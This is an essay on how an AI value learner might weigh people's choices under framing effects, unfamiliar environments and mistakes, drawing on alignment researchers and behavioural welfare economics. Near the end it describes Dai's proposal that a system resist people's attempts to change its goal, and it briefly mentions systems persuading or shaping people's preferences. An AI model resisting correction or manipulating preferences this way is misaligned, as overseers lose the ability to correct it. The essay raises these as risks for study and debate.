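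The agenda puts preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. Suppose someone's answer about a conscious lawn favours mowing it by 5, while their general wish not to cause pain favours leaving it alone by 3. With both at full weight, the total favours mowing. If the answer's weight falls to 0.2, it contributes only 1, and the total favours leaving the lawn alone. Discounting the strange answer makes the result depend on preferences that the person formed in ordinary life, so it helps only if the learner extends those preferences sensibly.

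Sometimes this is fairly easy. A preference for "natural" food may stop making sense in a world with many new ways to produce food, but people who want natural food often want it to be healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas are easier to apply there. In other cases, Armstrong would call the preference factually wrong. People often expect that reaching a goal will satisfy them for years, when the feeling will soon fade. The learner can then correct that expectation instead of giving less weight to what the person wants.

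By 2022, Armstrong's work centred on this kind of extension. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says an old concept sometimes has one natural successor and sometimes several. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm things feel. He also describes an AI that learns to prefer images of smiling people, all with the word "happy" printed on them. When it discovers it can change the text without changing the face, it should list both possible goals instead of silently picking one. A learner could do the same with the conscious lawn and ask the person which reading they meant.

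### Preferences that help to predict a person

Armstrong's rule requires someone to decide which situations are extreme. Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, has suggested calling a preference competent if a model of the person that includes it reliably predicts their choices across many contexts, especially ones they might really face. A preference is incompetent if the person's answer changes with the order of the arguments or the way the question is asked, and attributing the preference to them explains little else that they do.

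Steiner proposes scoring a model, roughly, by the number of bits of prediction it provides minus the number needed to describe it. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss, so a learner with no idea which of two options someone will choose needs one bit to record each choice, while a learner with a good model needs fewer bits overall.

The 1981 disease-outbreak experiment illustrates this, if we treat its 307 students as one typical person answering many times. Across both wordings, 47% chose the sure programme. A model in which people just slightly prefer the gamble saves less than 1 bit out of 307, and describing the model would take more than that. By this measure, people have no competent preference between the two programmes. But a model that predicts 72% will choose the sure programme under the lives-saved wording, and 22% under the deaths wording, saves 59 bits. It gets a positive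 score if describing it takes fewer than 59 bits.

A learner that relied on prediction alone would therefore conclude that people want the gamble whenever somebody mentions deaths. Steiner answers that people also have views about how others should interpret them. For example, they call some of their own habits addictions or biases, and don't want a learner to treat these as what they really want. He calls these views meta-preferences, and the measure needs them. It must also be restricted to models that describe people as having preferences, since the best predictor of someone's behaviour might not include any.

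A strong preference can also score badly because it rarely comes up. De Font-Reaulx's wish not to find a scorpion in the bedroom predicts almost nothing about an ordinary week. Steiner accepts that competence isn't the same as importance, but doubts that a preference with almost no predictive value could matter much.

Steiner compares preferences to the ideal gas law, which describes gases well under some conditions and badly under others. Several models of a person may make the same predictions in familiar situations but disagree in strange ones, and he argues in *Goodhart* that there need not be any fact about which is right. He also concedes that competence doesn't capture everything that can go wrong when a system learns preferences. For example, a system that persuades people of something they aren't competent to judge violates no competent preference, but something still seems to have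 gone wrong.

### The philosophers' strange cases

Philosophers have a similar dispute about the cases they invent to test their theories. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, Edouard Machery reviews experiments on these cases and finds that people's judgements about nearly all of them vary with who is asked or how the case is presented. Judgements about trolley cases, for instance, depend on which case comes first. The differences are rarely large, but several can combine. Machery concludes that most of these judgements are unreliable, that judgements about untested cases probably are too, and that philosophers should suspend judgement about any case not known to be an exception. A value learner that followed this advice would discard choices in such cases rather than discount them.

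Machery thinks people are good at telling right from wrong in normal circumstances. He blames their unreliable judgments about philosophers' cases on features those cases tend to share. They are unusual, they separate things that normally go together, and they mix superficial details with the ones that matter. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017) explains that philosophers can hardly avoid such cases, because rival theories agree about everyday life and only a case unlike everyday life can show which is better. The designer of a value learner has the same problem. Ruth's £7 lentils were informative only because they separated the price of a dish from whether it contained meat.

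Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, reply that some famous cases aren't strange. In one of them, Paul's wife is late home, so he phones a hospital and hears that a woman with her name has been admitted. The patient is somebody else, but his wife is in another hospital a few miles away. Paul had good reason to believe that his wife was in hospital, but his belief was true only by luck. In a survey covering 23 countries, between 70% and 90% of people said that he didn't know she was in hospital.

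The Gettier case separates a good reason from the truth, which normally go together, yet people everywhere give much the same answer. In *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, Hawke and Schoonen use this agreement to reject Machery's inference from the tested cases to all others. They still accept a narrower caution about remote possibilities, such as worlds with different laws of nature.

People can agree and still be wrong, and judgements about knowledge may be more stable than judgements about values. But Paul's story suggests that a case can be new to people without confusing them. Ruth had never seen lentils at £7, but she knew what lentils, beef and pounds were. A learner has much less reason to discount her choice of lunch than the verdict of a player who has just found a civilisation inside a computer game.

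### Trusting the people who are there

Rohin Shah, who led the 2019 study on learning people's biases, agrees with Dai that quick, intuitive value judgements may go badly wrong in new environments. He is less sure that explicit reasoning will fail there, since it has worked well in places very different from those in which humans evolved. It may also help people notice when their intuitions have stopped making sense.

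Dai replied that careful reasoning can be wrong for a long time, and that some arguments are extremely persuasive but false. Shah agreed on balance. In the Nairobi experiment, thinking for longer helped the students with only some kinds of question, which is also some reason for caution. Another critic distrusts reasoning more than instinct, because a grand theory might lead people to support mass killing when their gut feeling would be against it. Dai came to think that intuition and reasoning should check each other. This suggests that a learner should record both a person's immediate reaction and their considered answer, and be more cautious when the two disagree.

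Dai has also proposed learning from idealised people. In a simplified version, the value learner would learn from a detailed computer simulation of a person living with others in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. Nobody there could manipulate that person or force them to deal with something new before they were ready.

Shah objected that he would often trust real people in a new situation more than idealised people judging it from a distance. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners. Hitchens then agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. He must already have known it was unpleasant, but the experience taught him something that descriptions had not.

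Paul Christiano and Dai answered that idealised people could also choose to have such experiences, once they had found a safe way to do it. Shah then withdrew the objection. Both sides ended up agreeing that experience can improve a judgement, so an unfamiliar environment isn't in itself a reason to ignore what people choose there. Dai sees a danger when people have to decide too quickly, before they have adjusted to their new environment.

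AI could greatly increase that pace. Dai worries that even well-intentioned systems could give people new powers, or new temptations, faster than their moral ideas can develop. A learner that discarded every choice people made in the new conditions would have to rely on what they had wanted under the old ones. Some of those wishes would still apply, but others would concern circumstances that no longer existed.

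### What experience teaches

People's later choices in a new environment may be more reliable than their first ones. The economist Charles Plott argued this in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), which proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have stable and coherent preferences but don't automatically act on them. They make mistakes in unfamiliar tasks, and find out what they want through "reflection and practice" if they have enough experience and a strong enough incentive.

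The hypothesis would give value learners a simple rule of discounting early choices and trusting later ones, but early mistakes can still be informative. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls that Kahneman criticised Plott for using psychology only to explain errors. Kahneman pointed out that people overestimate distances in fog, and that this error shows they treat blur as a sign of distance, as they also do on a clear day. A learner can likewise use people's mistakes in a strange environment to learn how they make ordinary choices.

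The best-known evidence for Plott's view concerns the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more highly once they own it. If an experimenter randomly gives mugs to half of a group and pens to the other half, about half of the people should want to swap. Usually fewer do. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, studied traders in two real marketplaces and found that the effect weakened as people gained experience. List also tested whether this was because people who don't get attached to their possessions are more likely to become traders, and found that experience itself played a significant part.

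The traders who showed no significant endowment effect were very experienced. They typically made at least six trades a month and had done so for years, so a value learner that waited for people to gain comparable experience would wait a long time. It's also unclear what the traders had learned. *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* distinguishes uncertainty about which item one would prefer from uncertainty about trading, and conjectures that the second matters more. If so, a novice who keeps the mug may just be wary of trading, and a value learner should not infer that they are fond of the mug.

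### When experience changes the preference

Repeated markets might also produce stable choices by giving people preferences they didn't have before. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, called this the shaping hypothesis. People with only a vague idea of what something is worth may judge it by its price, even when the price is no guide to how much they will enjoy it. Loomes and colleagues found signs of this in a 2003 experiment.

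In its simplest form, the hypothesis says that a person's next bid is

new bid = old bid + θ × (last price − old bid)

where θ is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the last price pulls the bid. Suppose Lena asks £1 to do something unpleasant and θ is 0.3. After five rounds in a market where the price stays at 40p, she will ask for about 50p. In a market where the price stays at £1.60, she will ask for about £1.50. In both markets her requests settle down, and a learner that saw only one of them might think that she had discovered what the task was worth to her.

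Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, tested this with a drink made of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet energy drink. After tasting it, 200 students said how much they would want to be paid to drink another 60 ml. They were randomly divided into small markets, and the middle request in each market set the price. Anyone who had asked for less than the price drank the 60 ml and was paid the price. The students did this six times, which gave them plenty of chances to learn how much they disliked the drink.

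Random assignment should have made the markets similar on average, and they should have stayed similar if people were discovering fixed preferences. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in bids, about what chance would produce. By the sixth round, they accounted for 57%. Students' bids had generally become more alike within each market, but they were converging on different amounts in different markets.

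People can learn from experience while it also shapes them, and the two effects can be hard to separate. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth £4 to Lena but she asks £6 for it. If the market price is £5, she misses a sale she would have welcomed and has a reason to ask for less next time. Asking for less would bring her closer to both what the ticket is worth to her and the market price. If the market price is £7, she sells anyway and her mistake costs her nothing, but she may still ask for more next time because the market price was high.

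Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, used this difference in auctions with 204 students. For some traders, they set prices so far from those traders' valuations that mistakes cost nothing, which left only the shaping effect. Uninformative prices moved valuations considerably. When the researchers restored the cost of mistakes, the effect sometimes weakened but did not disappear. They still reject the idea that preferences are completely malleable, and think people have underlying preferences of some kind that irrelevant influences can shift, possibly for a long time.

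Other experiments found different patterns. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* reports little sign that people moved their bids towards past prices, but strong evidence that they bid less after a bad result. A little experience removed preference reversals like Omar's with his two bets, but the opposite reversal appeared with more experience. *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2010) reports that repeated markets shrank the gap between buying and selling prices but didn't remove preference reversals.

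The case for waiting until people have gained experience is therefore good for the endowment effect and mixed elsewhere. To test whether experience has revealed a preference or created one, a learner should compare people who gained their experience separately. If isolated groups reach the same valuation, they have probably learned something about the thing itself. Tufano's groups reached different valuations.

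### The fruit nobody tries

People also can't learn from experiences they avoid. In *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019), 646 people shopped for imaginary fruit over 10 or 20 rounds. Each unit of a fruit was worth a fixed number of points, which the experimenters later turned into money, but shoppers saw only a rough guess at that number until they first bought the fruit. They could always buy bread instead, which was worth 65 points.

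Suppose a fruit is worth 78 points and a shopper first guesses 55. A shopper who follows that guess will keep buying bread and never discover the mistake. If the guess is 78 and the true value is 55, the shopper will try the fruit and correct the mistake. People therefore tend to discover when they have guessed too high but not when they have guessed too low. The shoppers learned most of the values, but they tried fewer new things over time, and their remaining beliefs became too pessimistic. Their choices had mostly settled while they were still missing out on fruit they had never tasted.

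The results show that even if people have fixed preferences to discover, stable choices don't prove that they have discovered them. They don't show that real people have such preferences, because the experimenters assigned the values. A traveller's tenth dinner in a foreign city is usually better evidence of their tastes than the first, but not if they found a tolerable restaurant on the second night and have eaten there ever since.

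### Staying close, waiting or asking someone wiser

A designer who distrusts choices in unfamiliar environments could try to keep people out of those environments. Steiner favours caution about moving the world into states where models of people's preferences disagree, because he doesn't believe those states contain a wonderful future that nobody can describe. Armstrong suggests a milder version, in which ambiguous extreme situations get a small penalty that other considerations can outweigh.

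Avoiding unfamiliar situations also has drawbacks. Dai points out that a player who never shuts down the computer game, just to be safe, could waste resources that might have done more good elsewhere. A commenter on *Goodhart* raises a more basic problem, which is that the future will differ from the past, so sometimes every option is unfamiliar. A new medical technology, for instance, changes the situation of patients who refuse it as well as those who accept it. The learner can then choose the less drastic option, but it still has to judge unfamiliar ones.

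Waiting works best when people can try something, compare it with what they had before and go back. It doesn't help with choices that can't be undone. Shah gives the example of a world in which everyone is permanently on recreational drugs that have no side effects. People there would have plenty of experience of that life, but would be unlikely to check whether it was what they had wanted. Waiting is also risky if the learner controls what people experience, since the learner could shape their preferences and then treat those preferences as something it had discovered.

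Idealised people would avoid both problems, because they could explore at their own pace while the real world stayed as it is. But nobody can run such a simulation, so the system has to predict what idealised people would say from real people, whose choices are already hard to interpret. Idealised people may also have no answer. Kahneman told Sugden that when people saw their own conflicting answers to the disease problem, they were dumbfounded, and neither wording seemed to them a better guide to what they really preferred.

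Under Dai's own proposal, the system's ultimate goal would refer to what idealised people would want, but the system would start by learning from real people as the best available guide. It could stop relying on them if their values later became corrupted, and Dai adds that it should resist their attempts to change its ultimate goal. But if the system had misjudged what idealised people would want, it would also resist the people trying to correct it, and might mistake their objections for corruption.

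In most unfamiliar environments, caution and waiting seem safer. The learner can give people's first choices little weight, let people try the new conditions on a small scale in separate groups, and give their choices more weight if the groups come to agree. In the meantime, it should avoid irreversible actions. The player who finds creatures in the computer game could pause it and save a copy to leave time to think about whether to delete them.

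## How do economists decide which choices to defer to?

Because people can't live through several retirements and compare them, a government writing pension rules has to rely on choices they have already made, including hasty and confused ones. For more than half a century, most economists treated all such choices as evidence of what was good for the people who made them. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, sort the objections to this practice into two groups: people may judge badly, and they may choose differently when an apparently irrelevant detail changes.

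In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed dealing with these problems separately. An economist first decides which choices merit deference and sets the others aside. She then compares options using all the remaining choices, even if some of them conflict.

### Menus and frames

In this framework, a choice situation consists of a menu and what Bernheim and Rangel call an ancillary condition and most later writers call a frame. A frame can be any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. The wording of the petrol sign, the default option and the time of the choice are all frames.

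Bernheim and Rangel separate frames from features of the options by imagining that a planner makes the decision. If the planner must give someone a red car or a green one, the colour means the same whoever chooses, so it is a feature of the car. The time of choosing is harder to classify. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, describes Norah, who picks an apple when asked which snack she wants in a week's time. A week later, she picks a Snickers to eat straight away.

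Bernheim and Rangel treat the time at which Norah chooses as a frame and accept that her choices conflict, because otherwise those choices couldn't guide a planner. If an apple ordered in advance and an apple picked on the spot counted as different things, Norah would never have contradicted herself, but a planner choosing her snack would be choosing between options she had never faced.

They allow that other economists may draw the line elsewhere. A driver who resents surcharges could insist that avoiding one is part of what he is paying for. The framework can't prove him wrong, but it shows that the disagreement is about what his options were.

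### A price between $3 and $5

After deciding which choices count, an economist says that x is better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel call this the unambiguous choice relation. If someone's choices are all consistent, this relation gives the same ranking as the traditional method.

Bernheim gives the example of a person whose price for an object varies between $3 and $5 depending on the frame. Suppose the object is Hana's mug, and nobody has a reason to set aside any of her answers. The mug is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her. A system acting for her could sell it for $6 and refuse an offer of $2, but it would have no basis for accepting or refusing $4. A learner that treated her answers as noisy readings of a single price would settle on a figure between $3 and $5 and become more confident in it with every answer.

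Bernheim proves that this is the only rule with three properties he considers essential. It never ranks options in a circle, such as apples above pears, pears above bananas and bananas above apples. It ranks one option above a second whenever the person never picks the second while the first is available. And it never implies that a choice was wrong if the economist has already decided to respect that choice. A rule that valued Hana's mug at exactly $4 would lack the third property, because it would imply that she was wrong to accept $3.

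The range shrinks only if someone finds a reason to exclude a frame. If Hana accepted $3 because she thought the offer was in pounds, her price is whatever she asks when she knows the correct currency. Deciding which choices to respect is therefore most of the hard work.

### What counts as a mistake

Defining a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences is circular, because economists infer those preferences from choices that aren't mistaken. The definition also assumes that true preferences exist, which Bernheim doubts and Robert Sugden denies in a critique that Thoma (2021) discusses.

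Bernheim's definition of a mistake has two conditions. The person's understanding of the options, or of their consequences, must conflict with information they already have, and they must choose differently from the same options when they understand them correctly. Suppose Norma looks inside two boxes and sees apples in the red one and pears in the yellow one. She later misremembers the pears as bananas, her favourite, and chooses the yellow box. This may still have been the right choice, because she may prefer pears to apples. If she looks inside again and takes the red box, the earlier choice was a mistake. The economist can establish this from the contents of the boxes and her better-informed choice, without first knowing her true preferences.

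Regret alone doesn't show that a choice was a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may have changed her mind. But if she says she thought there were bananas inside, she has identified a misunderstanding. Bernheim applies the same reasoning to American visitors who look left in London and step in front of a bus. A visitor who says "I thought it was safe to cross", and who waits at the kerb whenever he notices the traffic, meets both conditions for a mistake.

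A change in behaviour between two frames isn't enough to exclude the choices made in one of them either. Raj Chetty and colleagues found that people bought less when price tags included sales tax than when shops added it at the till. They assumed that shoppers chose correctly when the tags included the tax. Bernheim objects that shoppers leaving the store knew about the tax, so they may have understood the price under both systems. Perhaps the tag made them think about giving money to the government. To exclude the choices made when the tax was added at the till, an economist would need evidence that shoppers forgot about it when they took things off the shelf.

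Bernheim and two colleagues used a stricter procedure in a study of financial education. They offered people pairs of investments, such as $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days and a plain promise of $24 in 15 days. Both pay about $24, so anyone who values them differently is responding to the description. If that person also fails a test on compound interest, the economist has grounds for excluding their choices about the first investment and keeping those about the second, without having to work out how they calculated the first one's value.

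The study also showed why better knowledge doesn't guarantee better choices. People who took a course on compound interest learned the subject and changed their valuations in the expected direction, but they weren't better off overall because they had responded indiscriminately to the motivational parts of the course.

In value-learning terms, Bernheim discards mistaken choices and takes the rest at face value. This requires less knowledge than modelling the distortion in a choice, since nobody has to estimate how large the distortion is. But the scheme gives each choice either full weight or none, so it has no natural way to handle a choice that is 60% likely to be a mistake.

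### Which unusual choices would go

Odd wording would be a reason to exclude a choice only if it had misled the person choosing. A driver who thinks the £1 surcharge comes on top of the £51 has misread the sign, so the learner should discard his choice if he chooses differently once he understands it. A driver who understands the prices but resents the word "surcharge" has made no mistake in Bernheim's sense.

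In the disease-outbreak problem, a student might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Nothing in the problem's text contradicts that reading, so the student's answer still counts. If the same student would gamble under the other wording, both answers count and neither programme ranks as better for that student.

The size of the stakes doesn't determine which choices to defer to. Frank could see on the scoreboard that he had an even chance of €10 or €10,000 when he refused €6,000, so nothing suggests that he misunderstood the offer. The Nairobi students who misjudged the cancer risk had misunderstood which answer would earn the bonus, so a learner should discard their answers as evidence of what they wanted, whether the bonus was $1.30 or $130.

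Unfamiliar environments cause the most misunderstandings, but Bernheim's definition doesn't clearly cover them. The shoppers in the earlier example bought bread, worth 65 points, because they guessed that an untried fruit was worth 55, when it was worth 78. Their guess didn't conflict with any information they had, so it wasn't a mistake under a literal reading of the definition. But Bernheim says elsewhere that we should defer to correctly informed judgements, which would exclude their guess. The broader reading suits a value learner better, because a learner that knows the fruit's value and still buys bread to copy the shoppers leaves each of them 13 points worse off.

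The player who discovers a civilisation inside a computer game may know every relevant fact and still have no idea what to do. Nobody can point to a setting in which players understand the matter better, so Bernheim's second condition for discarding a choice can't be met, and the choice is kept. Non-attitudes are kept for the same reason.

### Five warning signs

An economist studying millions of choices can't interview everyone who made them. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five circumstances in which people's choices are especially likely to differ from their real interests.

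| Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|
| Passive choice | At four companies, enrolling new employees automatically raised participation in the pension plan by 50 to 67 percentage points |
| Complexity | For every 10 funds that an employer added to the menu, participation fell by 1.5 to 2 points |
| Limited personal experience | After employees at Enron and WorldCom lost savings they had put in company stock, workers elsewhere did little to reduce their own holdings |
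| Third-party marketing | Funds that track the same share index charge fees that differ by a factor of ten, and some people pay the high ones |
| Choices spread over time | People plan to make an effort later, then refuse when the time comes |

These are reasons to investigate, but they don't prove that someone made a mistake. For example, the impatience that Evans and colleagues modelled can lead someone to plan an effort well in advance and then back out on the day, without misunderstanding anything at either time.

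When people's plans conflict with what they later choose, many economists defer to the plans. Bernheim points out that some cultures admire living in the moment, and he wonders whether these economists are hard workers who want everyone else to live as they do.

The list gives some reason to doubt that contrived choices are the ones to worry about. Joining a pension plan by ignoring a letter from an employer shows four of the five signs: the choice is passive, complicated, outside the person's experience and spread over decades. The students in the disease experiment actively chose between two short descriptions, and their choice clearly shows only one sign, lack of experience. A learner that discounted choices just because a researcher had arranged them could end up relying more on the pension choice.

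### Learning from people the frame does not move

Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires knowing what each person would choose under different frames, but most datasets record each person's choices under only one. Each student in the disease experiment, for example, saw a single wording. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) found a way to learn something from such data.

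They assume that frames are assigned at random, that the frame doesn't change what people prefer, and that anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers it. They also assume that the frame shifts people's choices in only one direction. In the disease problem, this means the lives-saved wording can draw students to the sure programme but never drive them away from it.

Under the deaths wording, 22% of students chose the sure programme even though that wording favours the gamble, so they would have chosen it under the lives-saved wording too. Under the lives-saved wording, 28% gambled, and by the same argument they would have gambled under either wording. Because the wording was assigned at random, both percentages apply to the whole population of students.

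| What the student would do | Share |
|---|---|
| Choose the sure programme under both wordings | 22% |
| Gamble under both wordings | 28% |
| Switch with the wording | 50% |

The consistent group is half the population, and 44% of it (22 out of every 50 people) prefer the sure programme. With only about 150 students per wording, the true figure could plausibly be from 34% to 54%, so the experiment doesn't show which programme most of the consistent students preferred.

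The figures don't show what the other half, the switchers, prefer. Without further assumptions, the share of the population that prefers the sure programme could be anywhere from 22%, if all the switchers really prefer the gamble, to 72%, if they all really prefer the sure programme.

To extend the 44% to everyone, a learner has to assume that people's preferences are unrelated to whether the frame changes their choice. Goldin and Reck call this assumption consistency independence and expect it to fail in many applications. People with strong preferences may be less affected by the frame. If students who want to gamble on saving everyone feel more strongly than those who want certainty, they will be overrepresented in the consistent group. For example, if 80% of the students whose choice changed with the frame actually preferred the sure programme, the share of all students who preferred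 it would be 62%.

Goldin and Reck found in pension data that employees whose enrolment depended on the default were more likely to want to be enrolled than those who chose consistently. Extending the consistent group's preferences to everyone would therefore have understated support for the plan.

They suggest two ways to learn about the switchers. One is to compare them with consistent people of the same age, education and so on. This works if preferences and consistency are unrelated among people alike in those respects. The other is to change how easily the frame influences people's choices without changing what they want, perhaps by having some of them memorise a long number before they choose.

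Suppose researchers gave some students more time to think, and the share choosing the sure programme rose from 22% to 30% under the deaths wording and fell from 72% to 68% under the other. The extra time would have made another 12% of students consistent, with 8% of all students now consistently preferring the sure programme and 4% the gamble. Two-thirds of these former switchers would prefer the sure programme, compared with 44% of the students who were consistent all along.

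The estimates also depend heavily on the assumption that the frame moves everyone the same way. Some students might react against the wording, for example by refusing to gamble because someone has mentioned deaths. If any number of students could do this, the share of the population that prefers the sure programme could be anything from 0% to 94%. The share of the consistent group that prefers it would be at most 44%, because students who react against the wording look like consistent ones and pull the estimate towards a half.

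People can also be consistently wrong. Both of the 1981 wordings left out half of the sure programme's outcome, so a student could give the same answer to both and still have overlooked something important. Applied to DeKay's 2026 experiment, Goldin and Reck's method puts the share of people who prefer the sure option between 53% and 76% with the usual incomplete descriptions, and between 65% and 75% with complete ones. Describing the options fully therefore narrowed the range by more than half, without anyone having to guess what the switchers wanted.

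### How often the ranking runs out

Bernheim and Rangel's rule would be of little use if people contradicted themselves about most pairs of options. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how often this happens. In one of their two datasets, 102 students chose among plans for receiving €48 in instalments, from every possible menu of those plans. Just over half of the students made inconsistent choices. For those students, the rule still ranked 80% of pairs on average, although it ranked half or fewer for 9% of the group.

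The other dataset recorded the groceries that 1,193 people living alone had bought over ten years. All of them made some inconsistent choices, but the rule ranked 99.2% of pairs of shopping baskets on average. The rule left a pair unranked if the person had bought each basket when they could have afforded the other, or had never bought either when the other was affordable. The comparison covered 120 baskets per person, about one for each month. The result is less impressive than it sounds because each basket appeared only about once, which gave people few opportunities to contradict themselves.

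Neither dataset came from an experiment that deliberately varied the frame, so the results don't show how well the rule would work in framing experiments. If Goldin and Reck's assumptions hold, the rule would rank the two programmes in the disease problem for only half of the students.

An incomplete ranking can still be enough for a decision. Bernheim and two colleagues studied default contributions to American pension plans, where employees behave as if opting out of the default were extremely costly. Economists disagree about whether to treat that apparent cost as real or attribute it to procrastination or inattention. But only employees who opt out bear the cost, and their average cost was much lower. Counting the cost in full rather than hardly at all therefore made little difference to which default was best.

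### Whether a learner needs a model of the chooser

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that the unambiguous choice relation typically ranks few options, and fewer as data accumulate. Once someone has chosen each of two options over the other, no later choice can restore the ranking. A learner that followed the rule would therefore become less able to compare the options it already knew about as it watched people in more frames. Rubinstein and Salant propose assuming that people have an underlying preference and modelling how each situation distorts it.

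In a version of one of their examples, a menu lists aubergine, beans and curry in alphabetical order. On Mondays, Tess picks curry if it is available and aubergine otherwise. On Fridays, she picks aubergine if it is available and curry otherwise. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks both dishes above beans but doesn't rank either above the other.

Now suppose that Tess reads down the menu and takes the first dish that is good enough, going back to the best one if none is. On Mondays she passes over the aubergine and chooses the curry, so she must prefer the curry. On Fridays she is less demanding and stops at the aubergine. With this model, we can infer which dish she prefers from the same choices.

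But the answer depends on the order in which Tess reads the menu, which her choices don't reveal. If she reads from the bottom up, she passes over the curry on Fridays to reach the aubergine, and the same reasoning shows that she prefers aubergine. A learner would need other evidence, such as a recording of her eye movements, to tell which dish she prefers.

A model can even overturn a ranking on which all of a person's answers agree. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who ranks b above a twice, ordering four options c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another. They assume that anyone who mistakenly reverses two options also reverses everything that belongs between them. Only two true orders fit both answers, c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c, and a is better than b in both. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank b above a. Whether that counts against the rule depends on how plausible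 the assumption is, and the example is not evidence that people make mistakes this way.

Consistent choices can mislead too. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008), Rubinstein and Salant describe a manager who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and always picks the one on top, without reading either. An observer who knows only the names will conclude that the manager prefers candidate A. They also imagine a person whose every choice minimises their own happiness. Bernheim would want to see some setting in which such a person chooses differently. If Norman never orders salad under any circumstances, Bernheim would not believe an economist who claims that Norman really prefers it and that habit always stops him from ordering it.

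The manager's case is easy to test by shuffling the files. It is harder to settle disputes between people who agree on a model of the process but disagree about what it implies. Bernheim imagines a model in which each option has two scores, u and s, and people choose the option with the highest s among those whose u is high enough. Norman thinks that u measures how much people like an option and s how noticeable it is, so people choose the most noticeable option that they like enough. Norma thinks that s measures liking and u noticeability, so people choose their favourite among the options they notice. Felicity thinks that both scores measure things people want and find hard to reconcile. All three predict the same choices, so a learner that adopted their model would still have to decide which score to maximise.

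## Should a learner correct people's choices for bias?

Norman, Norma and Felicity could try to settle their argument by showing people their choices and asking whether they stand by them. If someone disowns a choice, a value learner has a reason to correct it that doesn't depend on an economist's opinion of what is good for that person. But people may change their answers because of how they were asked, in which case the learner has replaced one doubtful answer with another.

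### What people would want if they knew more

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic case for correction in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which their behaviour shows, from their true preferences. Manifest preferences can rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi thought social policy should satisfy true preferences, except antisocial ones such as envy and sadism. Excluding those is separate from correcting mistakes, since a spiteful person may not be mistaken.

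Philosophers call these preferences idealised because they are what a person would prefer under better conditions. Peter Railton refined the idea in 1986 with the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, so milk would make him worse and clear fluids would help. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the real, ill Lonnie to want, rather than what the informed Lonnie would want for himself. For example, someone who knows everything about a city doesn't need a guidebook, but would tell his ignorant self to buy one.

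Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, extended the idea to all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed. Dai's proposal to simulate people in a safe environment is similar.

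Nobody can observe a fully informed person, but researchers can give real people a little more information or time and see which choices they change. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) explain that such experiments rest on the assumption that choices made under conditions closer to the ideal are closer to what people would ideally want. They accept that this assumption can fail. For example, someone who learns the risks of flying but not those of driving may well decide to drive, and be in more danger than before.

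Psychologists have tried two small improvements of this kind on problems like the 1981 disease outbreak. Benjamin and colleagues describe two papers in which people wrote down their reasons before choosing. In one, the difference between the lives-saved and deaths wordings disappeared. In the other, it shrank in all three experiments but remained. In two other papers, people saw both wordings together, and the share who gambled fell between the shares under each wording alone. For the 1981 problem, that could mean anything from 28% to 78%. The political scientist James Druckman treated such answers as people's preferences without the influence of a frame. Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and Tversky said only that a mixed description may help because it draws attention to both sides. Neither Druckman nor McNeil's team recorded the same person's choice under each wording, so they could not find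 out which answer, if any, a person would disown.

### Savage changes his mind

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage two choices between gambles, which can be described as draws from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
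| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. These answers broke a rule of his own theory, the sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore any event that gives the same result whichever option they choose. Within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same either way, and the two choices are identical if those tickets are ignored. Savage thought it over, switched to gamble 3 and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

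Allais considered the original answers reasonable. Gamble 2 risks a fortune the person could have for certain. In the second choice neither option guarantees a win, so a person may as well try for the larger prize.

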